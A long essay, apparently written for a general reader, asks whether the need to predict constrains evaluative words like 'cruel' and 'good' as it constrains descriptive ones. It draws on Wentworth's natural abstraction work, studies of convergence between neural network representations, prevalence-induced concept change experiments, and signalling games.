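# Whether the need to predict constrains evaluative words as it constrains descriptive ones

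## The claim that prediction makes concepts match causes

Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that minds which predict the world accurately will end up with the same concepts. The same causes operate for everyone, and a mind that ignores them when it sorts things into kinds will make bad predictions and have to sort again. For example, a forager who groups death cap mushrooms with the edible ones they resemble will wrongly expect death caps to be safe, and may be poisoned. On this view, the need to predict explains why unrelated languages all have a word for water, and a machine that had to forecast floods would need some counterpart of "water" too.

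The usual examples are descriptive terms, such as "blue", "water" and "temperature", which speakers use to say what something is like. But people also use evaluative terms, such as "good", "fair", "harm" and "cruel", to say that something is good or bad, or that one should do it or avoid it. It is much less obvious what wrong predictions a person would make by applying "cruel" differently from everyone else. If the need to predict constrains evaluative terms, separate communities, and machines as well, should tend towards the same ones. Otherwise, the terms may be free to change without anything in the world to correct them.

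### The argument in steps

Written out as three premises and a conclusion, the convergence argument goes like this.

1. The world has one causal structure, and all speakers and machines face it alike.
2. All of them have to predict. A wrong prediction can cost an animal its dinner or its life, and training penalises a machine for its mistakes.
3. Accurate prediction forces a mind's concepts onto the causal structure of the world.
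4. So minds that predict accurately come to have the same concepts, or nearly the same.

Premise 3, the one at issue, relies on predictive pressure. People keep or revise a concept depending on how well the predictions they make with it turn out, and training does something similar to a machine. This pressure works only where there is an error signal, which is information from which a speaker can learn that they misapplied a term in a particular case. When the forager wrongly calls something "edible" and eats it, the vomiting that follows is the error signal.

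One can doubt premise 3 for every concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously argued that two theories may agree on every observation and still divide up the world differently. One can also accept the premise for "water" but deny it for "cruel", on the grounds that bad forecasts can correct only the concepts used to make them. The general doubt matters even to someone who cares only about evaluative words, because if prediction does not settle a concept like temperature, it is hardly fair to complain that prediction does not settle "good".

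### Temperature as the model case

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), has tried to express premise 3 mathematically. In *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he explains the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, mostly the ones humans already use. These abstractions consist of whatever information about a thing still matters far away from it.

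A gas shows how this is supposed to work. Take a sealed container, and let *X* be the exact state of the gas at one end: the position and velocity of every molecule. Let *Y* be the state of the gas at the other end. Nearly all of the facts in *X* are useless for predicting *Y*, because the molecules collide constantly and each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where they were. What does carry over is the temperature. Call it *S*, a summary that one can compute from *X*. Then, to a very good approximation,

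*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *S*)

Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the far end by also learning where every molecule at the near end is. More generally, a summary *S* of a system *X* is a natural concept when distant facts *Y* are independent of *X* given *S*, and *S* leaves out as much as it can. Without the second condition, *X* would count as a summary of itself. Wentworth's telephone theorem shows that, in worlds like ours where things act directly only on their neighbours, the only information that stays relevant over a long distance is information that survives each step almost perfectly.

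Wentworth's favourite evidence that human concepts are natural abstractions is how quickly babies learn words. By Wentworth's rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple". Finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples, but a baby needs only one or two. The baby must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from.

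In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) examine how much accurate prediction guarantees. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign exactly the same probabilities to everything they can observe in two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of gas. Each agent explains the connection between the chunks by some hidden quantity, or "latent variable". The only restriction on this variable is mediation, which means that the two chunks must be independent of each other given its value. Bob may choose any variable that meets this condition. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of his.

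Alice can be sure that Bob's quantity contains hers exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either chunk alone is enough to work it out. Temperature meets this condition. Redundancy is sufficient because anything each chunk reveals separately must be common to both, and Bob's quantity captures everything they have in common. It is necessary because Bob may choose the complete state of either chunk as his hidden quantity, so Alice's quantity has to be computable from each chunk alone.

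Premise 3 as it stands has a problem, because Bob can use the complete state of one chunk and predict as well as Alice does without having a concept of temperature. He has only an enormous list from which somebody could calculate it. The theorem guarantees that Bob's terms can be translated into Alice's, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that they have the same concepts. The translation can also work in only one direction, as an example with coins shows. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Someone who knows the bias can name the winning side with very little uncertainty (at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss). But "mostly heads" fits a bias of 0.6 as well as a bias of 0.9, so the coarse concept can't be translated back into the fine one.

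Wentworth grants something similar in the AXRP interview: a system could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise. The expectation that real minds don't work this way depends on pressures beyond the need to predict. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will often settle on natural latents, because these are the smallest quantities that do the job, and that a system with unreliable inputs will too, because natural latents can be recovered from many different inputs. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The need to predict may well lead minds to represent temperature when memory is scarce, but it isn't enough by itself. Not every system has a natural latent, so for any other word one must first ask whether it names one.

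### Neural networks that seem to agree

The other version of the convergence argument starts from measurements on AI models. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that resemble each other in relevant ways get similar lists. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if one has learned from pictures and another from text. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and pictures and texts correspond to those shadows.

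Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, reconstruct the theoretical case. It assumes that the world is a sequence of events and that every medium records each event exactly, with one record per event. For any two events *a* and *b*, log [*P*(*a*,*b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. A table of these values is the same whether it is compiled from pictures or from words. Some common training methods push a network's representations towards that table, so with unlimited data and capacity, networks trained this way would all arrive at the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. The empirical case rested on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision network and of its caption in a language model, then counted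 the overlap. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

This evidence drew several criticisms in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks. If each representation has *d* numbers and the experimenter tests *n* inputs, some measures give unrelated networks a similarity of order *d*/*n* by chance, so wider networks score higher even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score. To correct for these effects, they shuffled the pairs, so that captions went with the wrong pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The growing agreement in overall arrangement then largely disappeared, but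 agreement about which items are near which others remained. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to this local agreement.

The similarity that remains between the networks may also be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with a far larger pool of candidates, and the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small pool, a photograph of a car and its caption both have other cars as their nearest neighbours, because nothing closer is available. In a large pool, the vision network finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Overlap held steady only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

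In the most recent contribution, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) partly defend the original hypothesis. They argue that its critics and defenders applied tests of different strength to the same models. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it among millions of items than among a thousand, so overlap collapses at least partly because the comparison is finer. They also trace the disappearance of overall agreement to the way the correction was made. Calibrating the best match over all layers can remove a trend that remains when one compares fixed layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Premise 3 therefore has fairly good support for categories as broad as "car" and "dog", but anything finer is still in dispute. This makes the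 premise harder to apply to evaluative words, which depend heavily on fine distinctions, such as the one between a strict teacher and a cruel one.

Shared data could explain even perfect agreement. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, generated artificial languages from grammars with the same upper-level rules and different lower-level ones, roughly as two human languages might express the same content in different words. Networks that learned different languages separately still developed similar middle layers, so hidden structure in the data is enough to make networks agree. In human writing, that structure may come from the causes of things or from habits that writers share, and similarity scores do not distinguish between these sources.

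Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If some state of a mind occurs whenever a dog is present, and also when a horse appears in bad light, why does the state represent dogs, rather than dogs-or-dim-horses? Correlation does not settle this question. Two networks with matching states might both represent dogs, or both represent dogs-or-dim-horses. Landau and Keren think that to determine what a state represents, one has to look at what it does for the system and how it contributes to success and failure in particular tasks.

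### From trees to the word "good"

Neither version of the argument so far establishes much about evaluative words. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth claims that the things humans care about tend to be abstractions, such as trees, windows and trousers, and hardly ever fluctuations of quantum fields. If so, a machine that predicts well will probably have concepts for the things people value. But Wentworth has elsewhere professed to be agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions, partly because values differ so much between distant cultures. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are likelier candidates, though perhaps only in surroundings made up mainly of human minds.

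In the sentence "it would be good to save that tree", every argument so far might hold for "tree" but not for "good". Two minds can agree on what a tree is, what will kill it and who will miss it, and still disagree about whether to save it.

A machine could also acquire a concept of human values just by learning to predict humans. Any visitor to Earth would soon need a shorthand for whatever humans call "good", because humans act on it. The visitor would likewise need a concept of the human outline, a shape that nobody would have thought of without meeting us. The natural abstraction hypothesis was supposed to imply that our concepts are more like that of a sphere, which the visitor would have had before arriving.

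Ramidi and Scharp challenge the step by considering neural networks. They accept that networks trained on different material share much of their structure, but deny that this shows the structure to be that of fundamental reality. "Dragon" occupies nearly the same place among its neighbours in English as its counterpart does in Portuguese, close to the words for serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Many philosophers hold that words such as "good" and "ought" are not about the world at all, and many of those who disagree take them to name something derivative. So even if every network gave "good" the same place, it would not follow that "good" names anything fundamental.

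This seems right, but a concept can be useful for prediction without being fundamental. Temperature depends entirely on what the molecules are doing, and it is still the standard example of a concept that is useful for prediction. The relevant question for premise 3 is whether "good" names something that forecasts depend on, at whatever level. Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation of the shared structure is compatible with either answer. They think that words occur together in patterns because things occur together in human experience, and that a word can belong to the resulting system without being about anything in the world.

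### Thin terms, thick terms and two kinds of prediction

Evaluative words differ in how much they describe. Thin terms, of which "good" and "ought" are the standard examples, have little or no descriptive content. Someone who hears only that a knife is good learns almost nothing about what it is like. Thick terms both describe and evaluate. To call a farmer cruel is to say, roughly, that the farmer makes others suffer and does not mind, and to condemn the farmer for it. The descriptive part of "cruel" is clearly of some use in predicting what will happen on the farm.

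What a speaker is trying to predict also matters. A forecaster who says "storm" and expects broken branches is making a world prediction, which uses the term to forecast something other than its own use, and can check it by looking at the trees. A newspaper editor who expects readers to call last night's weather a "storm" is making a usage prediction, which forecasts how other speakers will apply the word, and can check it by listening to readers. For "storm", the two seldom diverge for long, because people stop listening to those who call every breeze a storm.

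Usage prediction is possible for every evaluative word, including "good". Children and politicians both do it. A language model does little else while it learns to predict text, which is one reason evidence from inside such models is hard to interpret. But usage prediction only keeps each speaker's use of a word in line with everyone else's, and the whole group's use can still change. If everyone begins to apply "cruel" more widely, the person who tracks usage best will do the same. Usage prediction can even conflict with world prediction. Wentworth, referring to politics, says in the AXRP interview that some words are "under social pressure to be bad abstractions".

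Saying that an evaluative word has "changed" can also mean three different things. Its form may change, as when a community replaces "good" with a new sound and uses it in the same way. Its extension, the set of things to which it applies, may change. Suppose people who had used "theft" only for taking objects begin to use it for copying files, and condemn the copying just as they condemned the taking. Or its evaluative role may change, which is how the term guides choice, praise and blame, whatever it applies to. Suppose a village goes on calling the same people "ambitious" but slowly begins to admire them for it. Drift is any change of these kinds that no error signal corrects. Nobody expects prediction to keep a word's sound fixed, so the open questions concern extension and evaluative role.

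### Four possible answers

Suppose a man keeps his dog on a short chain outdoors all winter and insists that this is not cruel. What could show that he is wrong?

One answer is that nothing could correct the man, or at least nothing comparable to what corrects a mistake about temperature. He may predict everything about the dog correctly, including how much weight it will lose and how it will cringe when he comes out with the bowl, and still withhold the word. None of his predictions fails because he withholds it. On this view, evaluative terms face no constraint like the one in premise 3, and where people have used them consistently, the cause is something else, such as habit or upbringing.

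Prediction may instead constrain an evaluative term only through its descriptive part. If the man denies that the dog suffers, the dog's behaviour and a vet's findings are evidence against him, just as a thermometer reading can be evidence against someone who says that the room is warm. If he admits the suffering but sees nothing in it to condemn, no further observation will show that he is wrong. On this view, prediction would partly constrain a thick term like "cruel" but would hardly constrain a thin term like "good", which describes so little.

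Other people may constrain the use of "cruel" where the dog does not. Neighbours have to decide whom to trust with their animals, what to punish and when to step in, and they can't do this smoothly if each applies the word by private standards. They will misunderstand a man who uses it in his own way, and may stop dealing with him. This answer traces the constraint to something other than prediction, most likely coordination. Speakers would discover errors through failed dealings with each other. Coordination could keep a word's use stable even if the word matched no cause outside the community, and it might stabilise different words in different communities.

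The remaining possibility is that there are moral facts and that they have effects. The wrongness of treating a creature in a certain way might itself help to explain later events, such as resentment, resistance, or the collapse of an arrangement that had looked secure. A concept that tracked the wrongness would then help people predict those events, and premise 3 would apply to moral words much as it applies to "temperature". If a word names whatever regulates its use, as causal theories of reference hold, "good" might even refer to such facts. The chained dog's owner would be mistaken in the same sense as the forager with the death caps, although his error signal might take much longer to arrive.

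## "Blue" and "unethical" when examples become rare

In everyday life, both events and other people correct a speaker's use of a word, so it is hard to tell which keeps that use steady. An experimenter can remove both for an hour. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) did this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* with "blue", "threat" and judgements about which experiments are ethical. In each case they made clear examples rare partway through, and people began to apply the concept to things they had earlier left out.

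### Seven studies without correction

In the first study, 21 Harvard students each looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the dot was blue. The colours ran in 100 small steps from very purple to very blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of this range throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in stages to 6% from the 351st dot onwards. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

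Students with a steady supply of blue dots used "blue" the same way at the end as at the start. Those who saw blue dots become rare began to use "blue" for in-between dots that they had earlier called not blue. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with 60 younger and 60 older adults in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*. One of the dots was purplish, a third of the way along the range. Among younger adults for whom blue dots became rare, 19% called it blue in the first 200 trials and 73% in the last 200.

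Levari and colleagues named the effect prevalence-induced concept change and tried to get rid of it. They warned some of a second group (39 students) that blue dots would become less common, but those students still widened "blue". In a study of 91 students, they asked some to give the same answer whenever a colour came up again. They also promised some of these students a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift, but with the bonus it was about 30% smaller on the statistical model's measure (a coefficient of 15.3 instead of 22.0). With another 37 students, it made no difference whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once. In a group of 22, some students saw blue dots become more common instead, and they narrowed "blue".

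In the sixth study, 48 students viewed 800 presentations of computer-generated faces, which ranged from harmless-looking to menacing. When menacing faces became rare, students began to call milder ones a threat.

The last study asked an evaluative question. Eighty-four students played members of a board that decides whether to allow experiments on people. Each read 240 short proposals and pressed "approve" or "reject" for each one. Some proposals were harmless, such as asking volunteers to list the cities they would most like to visit. Some were plainly bad, such as asking volunteers to lick frozen human faeces. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant, telling them it relieves itching, and recording their reaction when it makes them itch. At first, each type made up a third of the proposals. For half of the students, the share of bad proposals then fell to about 4%, and these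 students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

The students decided what to forbid without ever applying the word "unethical", and Levari and colleagues infer the concept from those decisions. Even so, the concept's extension seems to have widened while its evaluative role stayed the same, since the students went on forbidding whatever fell under it.

### How well the effect holds up

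The evidence is better for "blue" than for "unethical". Devine and colleagues found both effects in their younger group, but in the older group the effect on dots was weaker and the effect on proposals was not statistically significant. Their modelling of the dots task suggests that one reason is older people's tendency to repeat their previous answers. The time between cases may also matter. In the original studies, the gap was less than a second between dots and about five seconds between proposals, which showed the smallest effect. Real ethics boards may wait days or weeks between hard cases. Hour-long computer experiments are therefore weak evidence for Levari and colleagues' suggestion that the effect may be one reason why words such as "trauma" have widened over decades.

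Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, applied the design of the ethics study to the concept of mental illness. They asked 138 students in Germany whether the behaviour or condition in each of 240 short descriptions was part of a mental illness. When clear cases became rare, the concept widened slightly (*p* = 0.02). But they estimate that a study of this size had only a 65% chance of detecting such an effect, and they call for larger studies.

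Lukas Roeseler reported in March 2026 that the first study's analysis could be reproduced, but that a student's attempt to repeat the study with online participants had failed. The report appears on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a web page that calls for replications.

Another failed replication concerned body size. In a 2022 study of 419 young women, those who saw thin bodies become more common became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, did not find this effect with 201 women in 2024. It doubts that its result is strong evidence, because the original design had a flaw. The 2022 study divided "thin" from "overweight" at a body mass index of 19.79, which is well inside the normal range. The bodies that women were unsure about had an index of roughly 23 to 32. These counted as "overweight",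 so they almost disappeared from the screen as thin bodies became more common, which left the researchers few ambiguous bodies with which to detect a change in judgement.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, suggest that social expectations shape the effect, because it appeared in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's. This seems too strong, since the study of young men that they cite reported an effect when the frequency of muscular bodies, rather than thin ones, changed.

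### Feedback reverses the shift

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling people if their answers are right changes how they judge. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without any. In both halves, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

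Without feedback, people again said "blue" to more of the in-between dots once blue ones were rare. With feedback, they said "blue" less often to dots of every colour, including some of the bluest. Feedback also made different people's answers follow almost the same curve, whereas without it they put the boundary in different places. Lyu and colleagues write that "the experimenters define" blue in the feedback condition.

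A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and "blue" with the made-up word "Bouba" for the rounded ones. Feedback again made people stricter when Boubas became rare. In the half without feedback, people became more generous if they did that half first, but otherwise kept the strict boundary they had learned with feedback.

This persistence also appears in a much larger study, *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), in which 803 people used an app to sort photographs of skin marks into melanomas and harmless moles. A round with feedback changed how strict people were in the next round, and the length of the gap between rounds made no significant difference. A round without feedback had no clear influence on the next. Experience without feedback apparently has little effect on later judgments, which is another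 reason to be careful about extending the original result from minutes to decades.

The medical studies also suggest that widening is the less robust of the two effects. Wolfe found no significant widening without feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. They also found no significant widening without feedback. With feedback, both groups became stricter when such cells were rare, though the professionals shifted less.

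### Why accuracy calls for a stricter boundary

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why correction makes people miss more blue dots. Suppose each dot gives the observer an impression of blueness, *x*, blurred by random noise. Impressions of blue dots form a bell curve centred on *d*′/2, and impressions of other dots form one centred on −*d*′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so *d*′ measures how well the observer can tell the two sorts apart. The midpoint between the curves' centres is 0.

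If a fraction *p* of the dots are blue, an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should say "blue" whenever

*p* × *f*(*x* | blue) > (1 − *p*) × *f*(*x* | not blue)

where *f* is the height of the relevant bell curve. Dividing one curve by the other gives e^(*d*′*x*), and taking logarithms puts the best boundary at

*x* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*′

When half of the dots are blue, the logarithm is 0 and the boundary lies at the midpoint. When only a tenth are blue and *d*′ is 2, the boundary moves to ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. The average blue dot lies at 1, so the observer misses slightly more than half of the blue dots. But the observer is wrong on only 7% of all trials, compared with 16% for someone who keeps the boundary at the midpoint. Nine dots in ten are not blue, so moving the boundary prevents more false alarms than it adds misses.

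The dots in the experiment did not follow bell curves, but the calculation gets the direction right. Lyu and colleagues also found that *d*′ hardly changed, meaning that people could tell the colours apart about as well as before. They changed how readily they said "blue".

The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a blue dot is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, (1 − *p*)/*p* becomes (1 − *p*)/(*kp*), and with *k* = 9 the boundary in the example returns to the midpoint. For dots, there is no reason to care more about one mistake than the other. For an ethics board, *k* would express how much worse it is to let a bad experiment through than to block a harmless one. Counting errors cannot determine that, so even a board with perfect feedback would need to make a value judgement before it knew how strict to be.

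People without feedback can't count their errors, so something else must cause the shift. Lyu and colleagues think people track how often they press each key. When people notice that they rarely say "blue" any more, they suspect that they have become too strict and compensate. Another explanation is that people judge each item by its rank among those they have seen recently, and a middling dot ranks as fairly blue after a long run of purple ones. Albrecht and Spektor cite evidence for this from later work by Levari, who weakened or removed the effect by extending the range of the rare category at the same time. The ranking explanation also fits the warned students better, since someone who expects fewer blue dots has little reason to worry about saying "blue" less often. But people often make poor use of such information, so the warning does not rule out Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

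Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a small neural network with a short-term memory would widen its categories as people do. They trained it to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two classes, divided at 0.5. The first 500 training numbers were spread evenly, and nine tenths of the next 500 were below 0.5. When they tested the network on mostly low numbers, without further correction, it did not widen the rare class of high numbers. It classified 61% of the high numbers correctly and hardly ever classified a low number as high, which they interpret as a shift towards the common class.

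In the simulation, the network did not widen the rare class, but this is weak evidence that it narrowed it. The labels near 0.5 were partly random, so some numbers below 0.5 were labeled as the rare class. In a test like this, even a boundary that stayed at 0.5 would find only about 60% of the rare items. The network had also received the right label for every training number, which makes it more like the people who got feedback than those who did not. Learning to avoid errors evidently did not make it widen the rare class.

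### Who drew the boundary

The feedback experiments don't support the conclusion that the world can correct "blue" but not "unethical", because the world did not correct "blue" in them either. Lyu and colleagues divided the range of colours at an arbitrary midpoint. The message after the key press was the only difference in what happened to dots just on either side of it. Observers could learn to predict only which answer the computer would accept, which is a very pure form of usage prediction. They would presumably have learned a boundary a third of the way along just as well, since they learned one for "Bouba", which had no established use beforehand.

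The experiments therefore show the power of correction. They give no evidence that causal structure keeps a concept from shifting, which is what premise 3 of the convergence argument requires.

People also supplied the labels for the leukaemia cells. Three specialists classified the 748 images, and all three agreed on only 547. But melanoma and leukaemia differ from categories that an experimenter defines, because an illness takes its course whatever specialists call it, and a patient who gets worse can show that they were wrong. Participants see the same word, "incorrect", whether it reflects a disease or an experimenter's choice, and feedback made them stricter in both cases.

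The difference would show up between communities. Two laboratories that divided the colours at different points could train two groups to use "blue" differently, and both uses could remain stable as long as the feedback lasted. But if two hospitals drew the line between moles and melanomas in very different places, patients declared healthy would keep dying, or healthy people would keep having operations, in at least one of them, and this would put pressure on the hospitals to change.

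### What could correct "unethical"

The dots varied on a physical scale, even if the boundary on it was arbitrary, but the scale for the research proposals came from people's opinions. Levari and colleagues paid 361 Americans online to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each proposed experiment should go ahead. After excluding five raters, they averaged the answers for each proposal and called the result its "objective ethicality", while admitting that the ratings were subjective and that such questions have no objectively correct answers. The raters agreed closely, but so would people who had all grown up with similar rules, whether or not those rules matched anything else.

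Nobody seems to have run the ethics task with feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe point out that no study has systematically compared the effects of rarity in tasks with and without a clear standard of correctness, and they mention unethical proposals as a case where the standard is unclear. The obvious way to add feedback would be to mark an answer wrong whenever it disagreed with the raters. Students would then probably learn to predict the opinions of the 356 raters, and become more reluctant to reject ambiguous proposals as bad ones became rare, just as people became more reluctant to say "blue".

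Events can't provide the error signal instead for proposals like these, which already state what will happen. A student who approves the study of the itching plant knows that the volunteers will itch. An experimenter could rewrite the proposals to leave the outcome open, and afterwards report how many volunteers had come to harm or complained. Those reports would correct bad forecasts of harm, and so would constrain the descriptive part of a thick term such as "harmful", but they would not settle how much itching is too much. Uses of "threat" are easier to correct in this way, because calling someone a threat is partly a forecast that they will do harm. In the face study, however, the faces did not belong to real people, so no one's later behaviour could show whether a judgment was right.

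Levari and colleagues nevertheless write that the widening happened "when it should not have". Their best argument is that the answers are inconsistent. A student who approves of a mild deception early on and rejects a very similar one later has treated like cases differently, apparently because of how many bad proposals came in between, which has nothing to do with whether the deception is acceptable. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't establish which of the two answers was wrong. The student might say that the early proposals were so shocking that the deception looked trivial beside them, and that its faults only became clear later. Deciding which answer was wrong would require a standard other than the student's own answers.

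*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) comes closest to a moral task with feedback, though it did not vary how common anything was. Participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save from death. Each group appeared as small figures inside the spots of a die. The groups were the same size, but the dice had different numbers of spots. For some participants, the computer marked it correct to save the group on the die with fewer spots, and for others, the group on the die with more. People learned these rules even though they are absurd as moral rules. Those who learned to favour fewer spots did so in about 94% of their choices during training, and both sets of participants kept to their rule after the feedback stopped.

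In a second experiment, with 240 people, one group of hostages became larger than the other after the training. Many participants then abandoned the rule if following it would have meant more deaths. But when the larger group was on the die with fewer spots, people who had learned to favour more spots saved it in only 66% of their choices, compared with 89% for people who had never received feedback. Arbitrary correction could therefore influence even decisions about life and death, though its influence was limited because participants already cared how many people would die. They could see from the start of each trial how many people each choice would save, so those who abandoned the rule did not do so because it had led to a false prediction.

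## Models in which signals gain meaning through successful action

In the feedback experiments, someone had decided beforehand which answers were right. Game theorists study a simpler case, in which signals start without meaning and players keep whichever uses work. Their models show what a word would come to cover if successful action shaped its meaning, and when this would differ from what accurate prediction requires.

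### Learning to signal

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969. In the simplest version, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, and sends signal 0 or signal 1 to a receiver. The receiver cannot see the state and chooses between two acts, one right in A and the other right in B. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses correctly, and 0 otherwise.

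The players communicate perfectly if 0 stands for A and 1 for B, but the reverse works just as well. Lewis called these two arrangements signalling systems. Each is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Players can reach a signalling system without understanding the game. Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, simulates this kind of learning with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which at first holds one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which at first holds one ball for each act. Each turn, both players draw a ball from the relevant urn and follow its label. After a success, they put the ball back and add another like it. After a failure, they only put it back. So if the sender happens to use 0 for A and the receiver chooses correctly, both become more likely to do the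 same again. With two equally likely states, the players always end up in a signalling system, and which one depends on luck in the early draws. Models of evolution, in which a strategy spreads if it does better than average, have the same outcome.

With more states, learning can get stuck. Barrett ran simulations of a million plays each and counted a run as a failure if the players were succeeding less than 80% of the time by the end. About 10% of runs failed with three states and three signals, and 59% with eight of each. In the failed three-state runs, two signals stood for the same state and the third stood for both of the others. Learners who also removed a ball after each failure did much better.

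Players in these games don't have to predict anything. The urns record only what has worked, so the games are a useful test of how much order in a language can arise without pressure to predict.

### When one signal has to cover several states

Real languages have far fewer words than there are situations to describe, so most words must cover many situations. Barrett gives the smallest example, with three equally likely states, A, B and C, and only two signals. The players can succeed at most two thirds of the time. They might use one signal for A and B and the other for C, or one for A and C and the other for B. Both languages reach the maximum, but neither can be translated word for word into the other.

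Even a language that never fails may divide the world arbitrarily. Another of Barrett's games has eight states and three senders, each with two signals. Each sender learns to split the states into two halves, and the three signals together pick out a single state. Barrett imagines that Wookiees, the aliens from *Star Wars*, have evolved such a language, with word pairs for "blue" and "green", "hot" and "cold", and "odd" and "even". The Wookiees could have split the eight states into quite different halves and been just as successful, but their philosophers conclude that colour, temperature and parity are the basic qualities of nature.

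This is a clear counterexample to the idea that success alone reveals the structure of the world. It counts less against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns worlds that have a structure to find. Barrett's eight states are perfectly symmetric, so no way of dividing them was better than the one the Wookiees used.

The similarity-maximising game, which the linguist Gerhard Jäger introduced in 2007, adds some of the missing structure. States are points in a space, and the payoff for an act shrinks as the state gets further from the one the act suits best, so a nearly right act still gets a partial payoff. *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor 2014) gives the example of someone who calls an apple "ripe" when it is slightly greener than ideal. The listener still gets a decent apple.

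In the best strategies, the sender always uses the signal that prompts the act best suited to the state. If the states lie on a line and two neighboring signals prompt acts that are ideal for states 2.5 and 6.5, the boundary between the signals falls halfway, at 4.5. For each signal, the receiver chooses an act suited to a state near the middle of the group that shares that signal. Evolution in these models usually produces groups of this kind, though not always the best ones. A group that includes two states also includes every state on the straight line between them, so the signals appear to follow real similarities.

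O'Connor warns against this reading. The distances in the model represent only payoffs, and one can describe the whole game without them by listing each act's payoff in each state. Two states count as the same point if each act has the same payoff in both, even if the states have nothing else in common.

O'Connor (2016) uses these models in *Games and Kinds* to challenge a popular theory of natural kinds. On that theory, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, as feathers, beaks and eggs do in birds, and useful words will correspond to these clusters. O'Connor argues that useful words can fail to match the clusters in two ways.

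Words may group similar things and still be conventional. Suppose that the plants in a valley vary evenly in height and leaf width, that both traits matter equally, and that the inhabitants have only two words for plants. They could use the words to distinguish tall plants from short ones, or broad-leaved plants from narrow-leaved ones. Either way, each word would cover plants that resemble each other, and neither language would work better.

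The more serious failure occurs when success depends on something other than clusters of properties. Words that exist to help people act successfully will then correspond to payoffs rather than to those clusters.

### A river with eight levels

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a river stands at one of eight levels each morning, all equally likely. A lookout who can see the river has two signals for advising fishers who can't. Act X, staying ashore, succeeds at levels 1, 2, 7 and 8, because the boats would run aground at the two lowest levels and capsize at the two highest. Act Y, launching the boats, succeeds at levels 3 to 6.

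If the lookout uses one signal for levels 3 to 6 and the other for the remaining levels, the fishers succeed every day. Learning with urns would tend towards this grouping. Once the fishers usually stay ashore on hearing a certain signal, the lookout succeeds more often by using that signal at levels 1 and 8. The urns contain no record that these levels are at opposite ends of the gauge. If the lookout grouped levels 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, each signal would cover two levels that suit the boats and two that don't, so the fishers would succeed half the time, as they would without a lookout.

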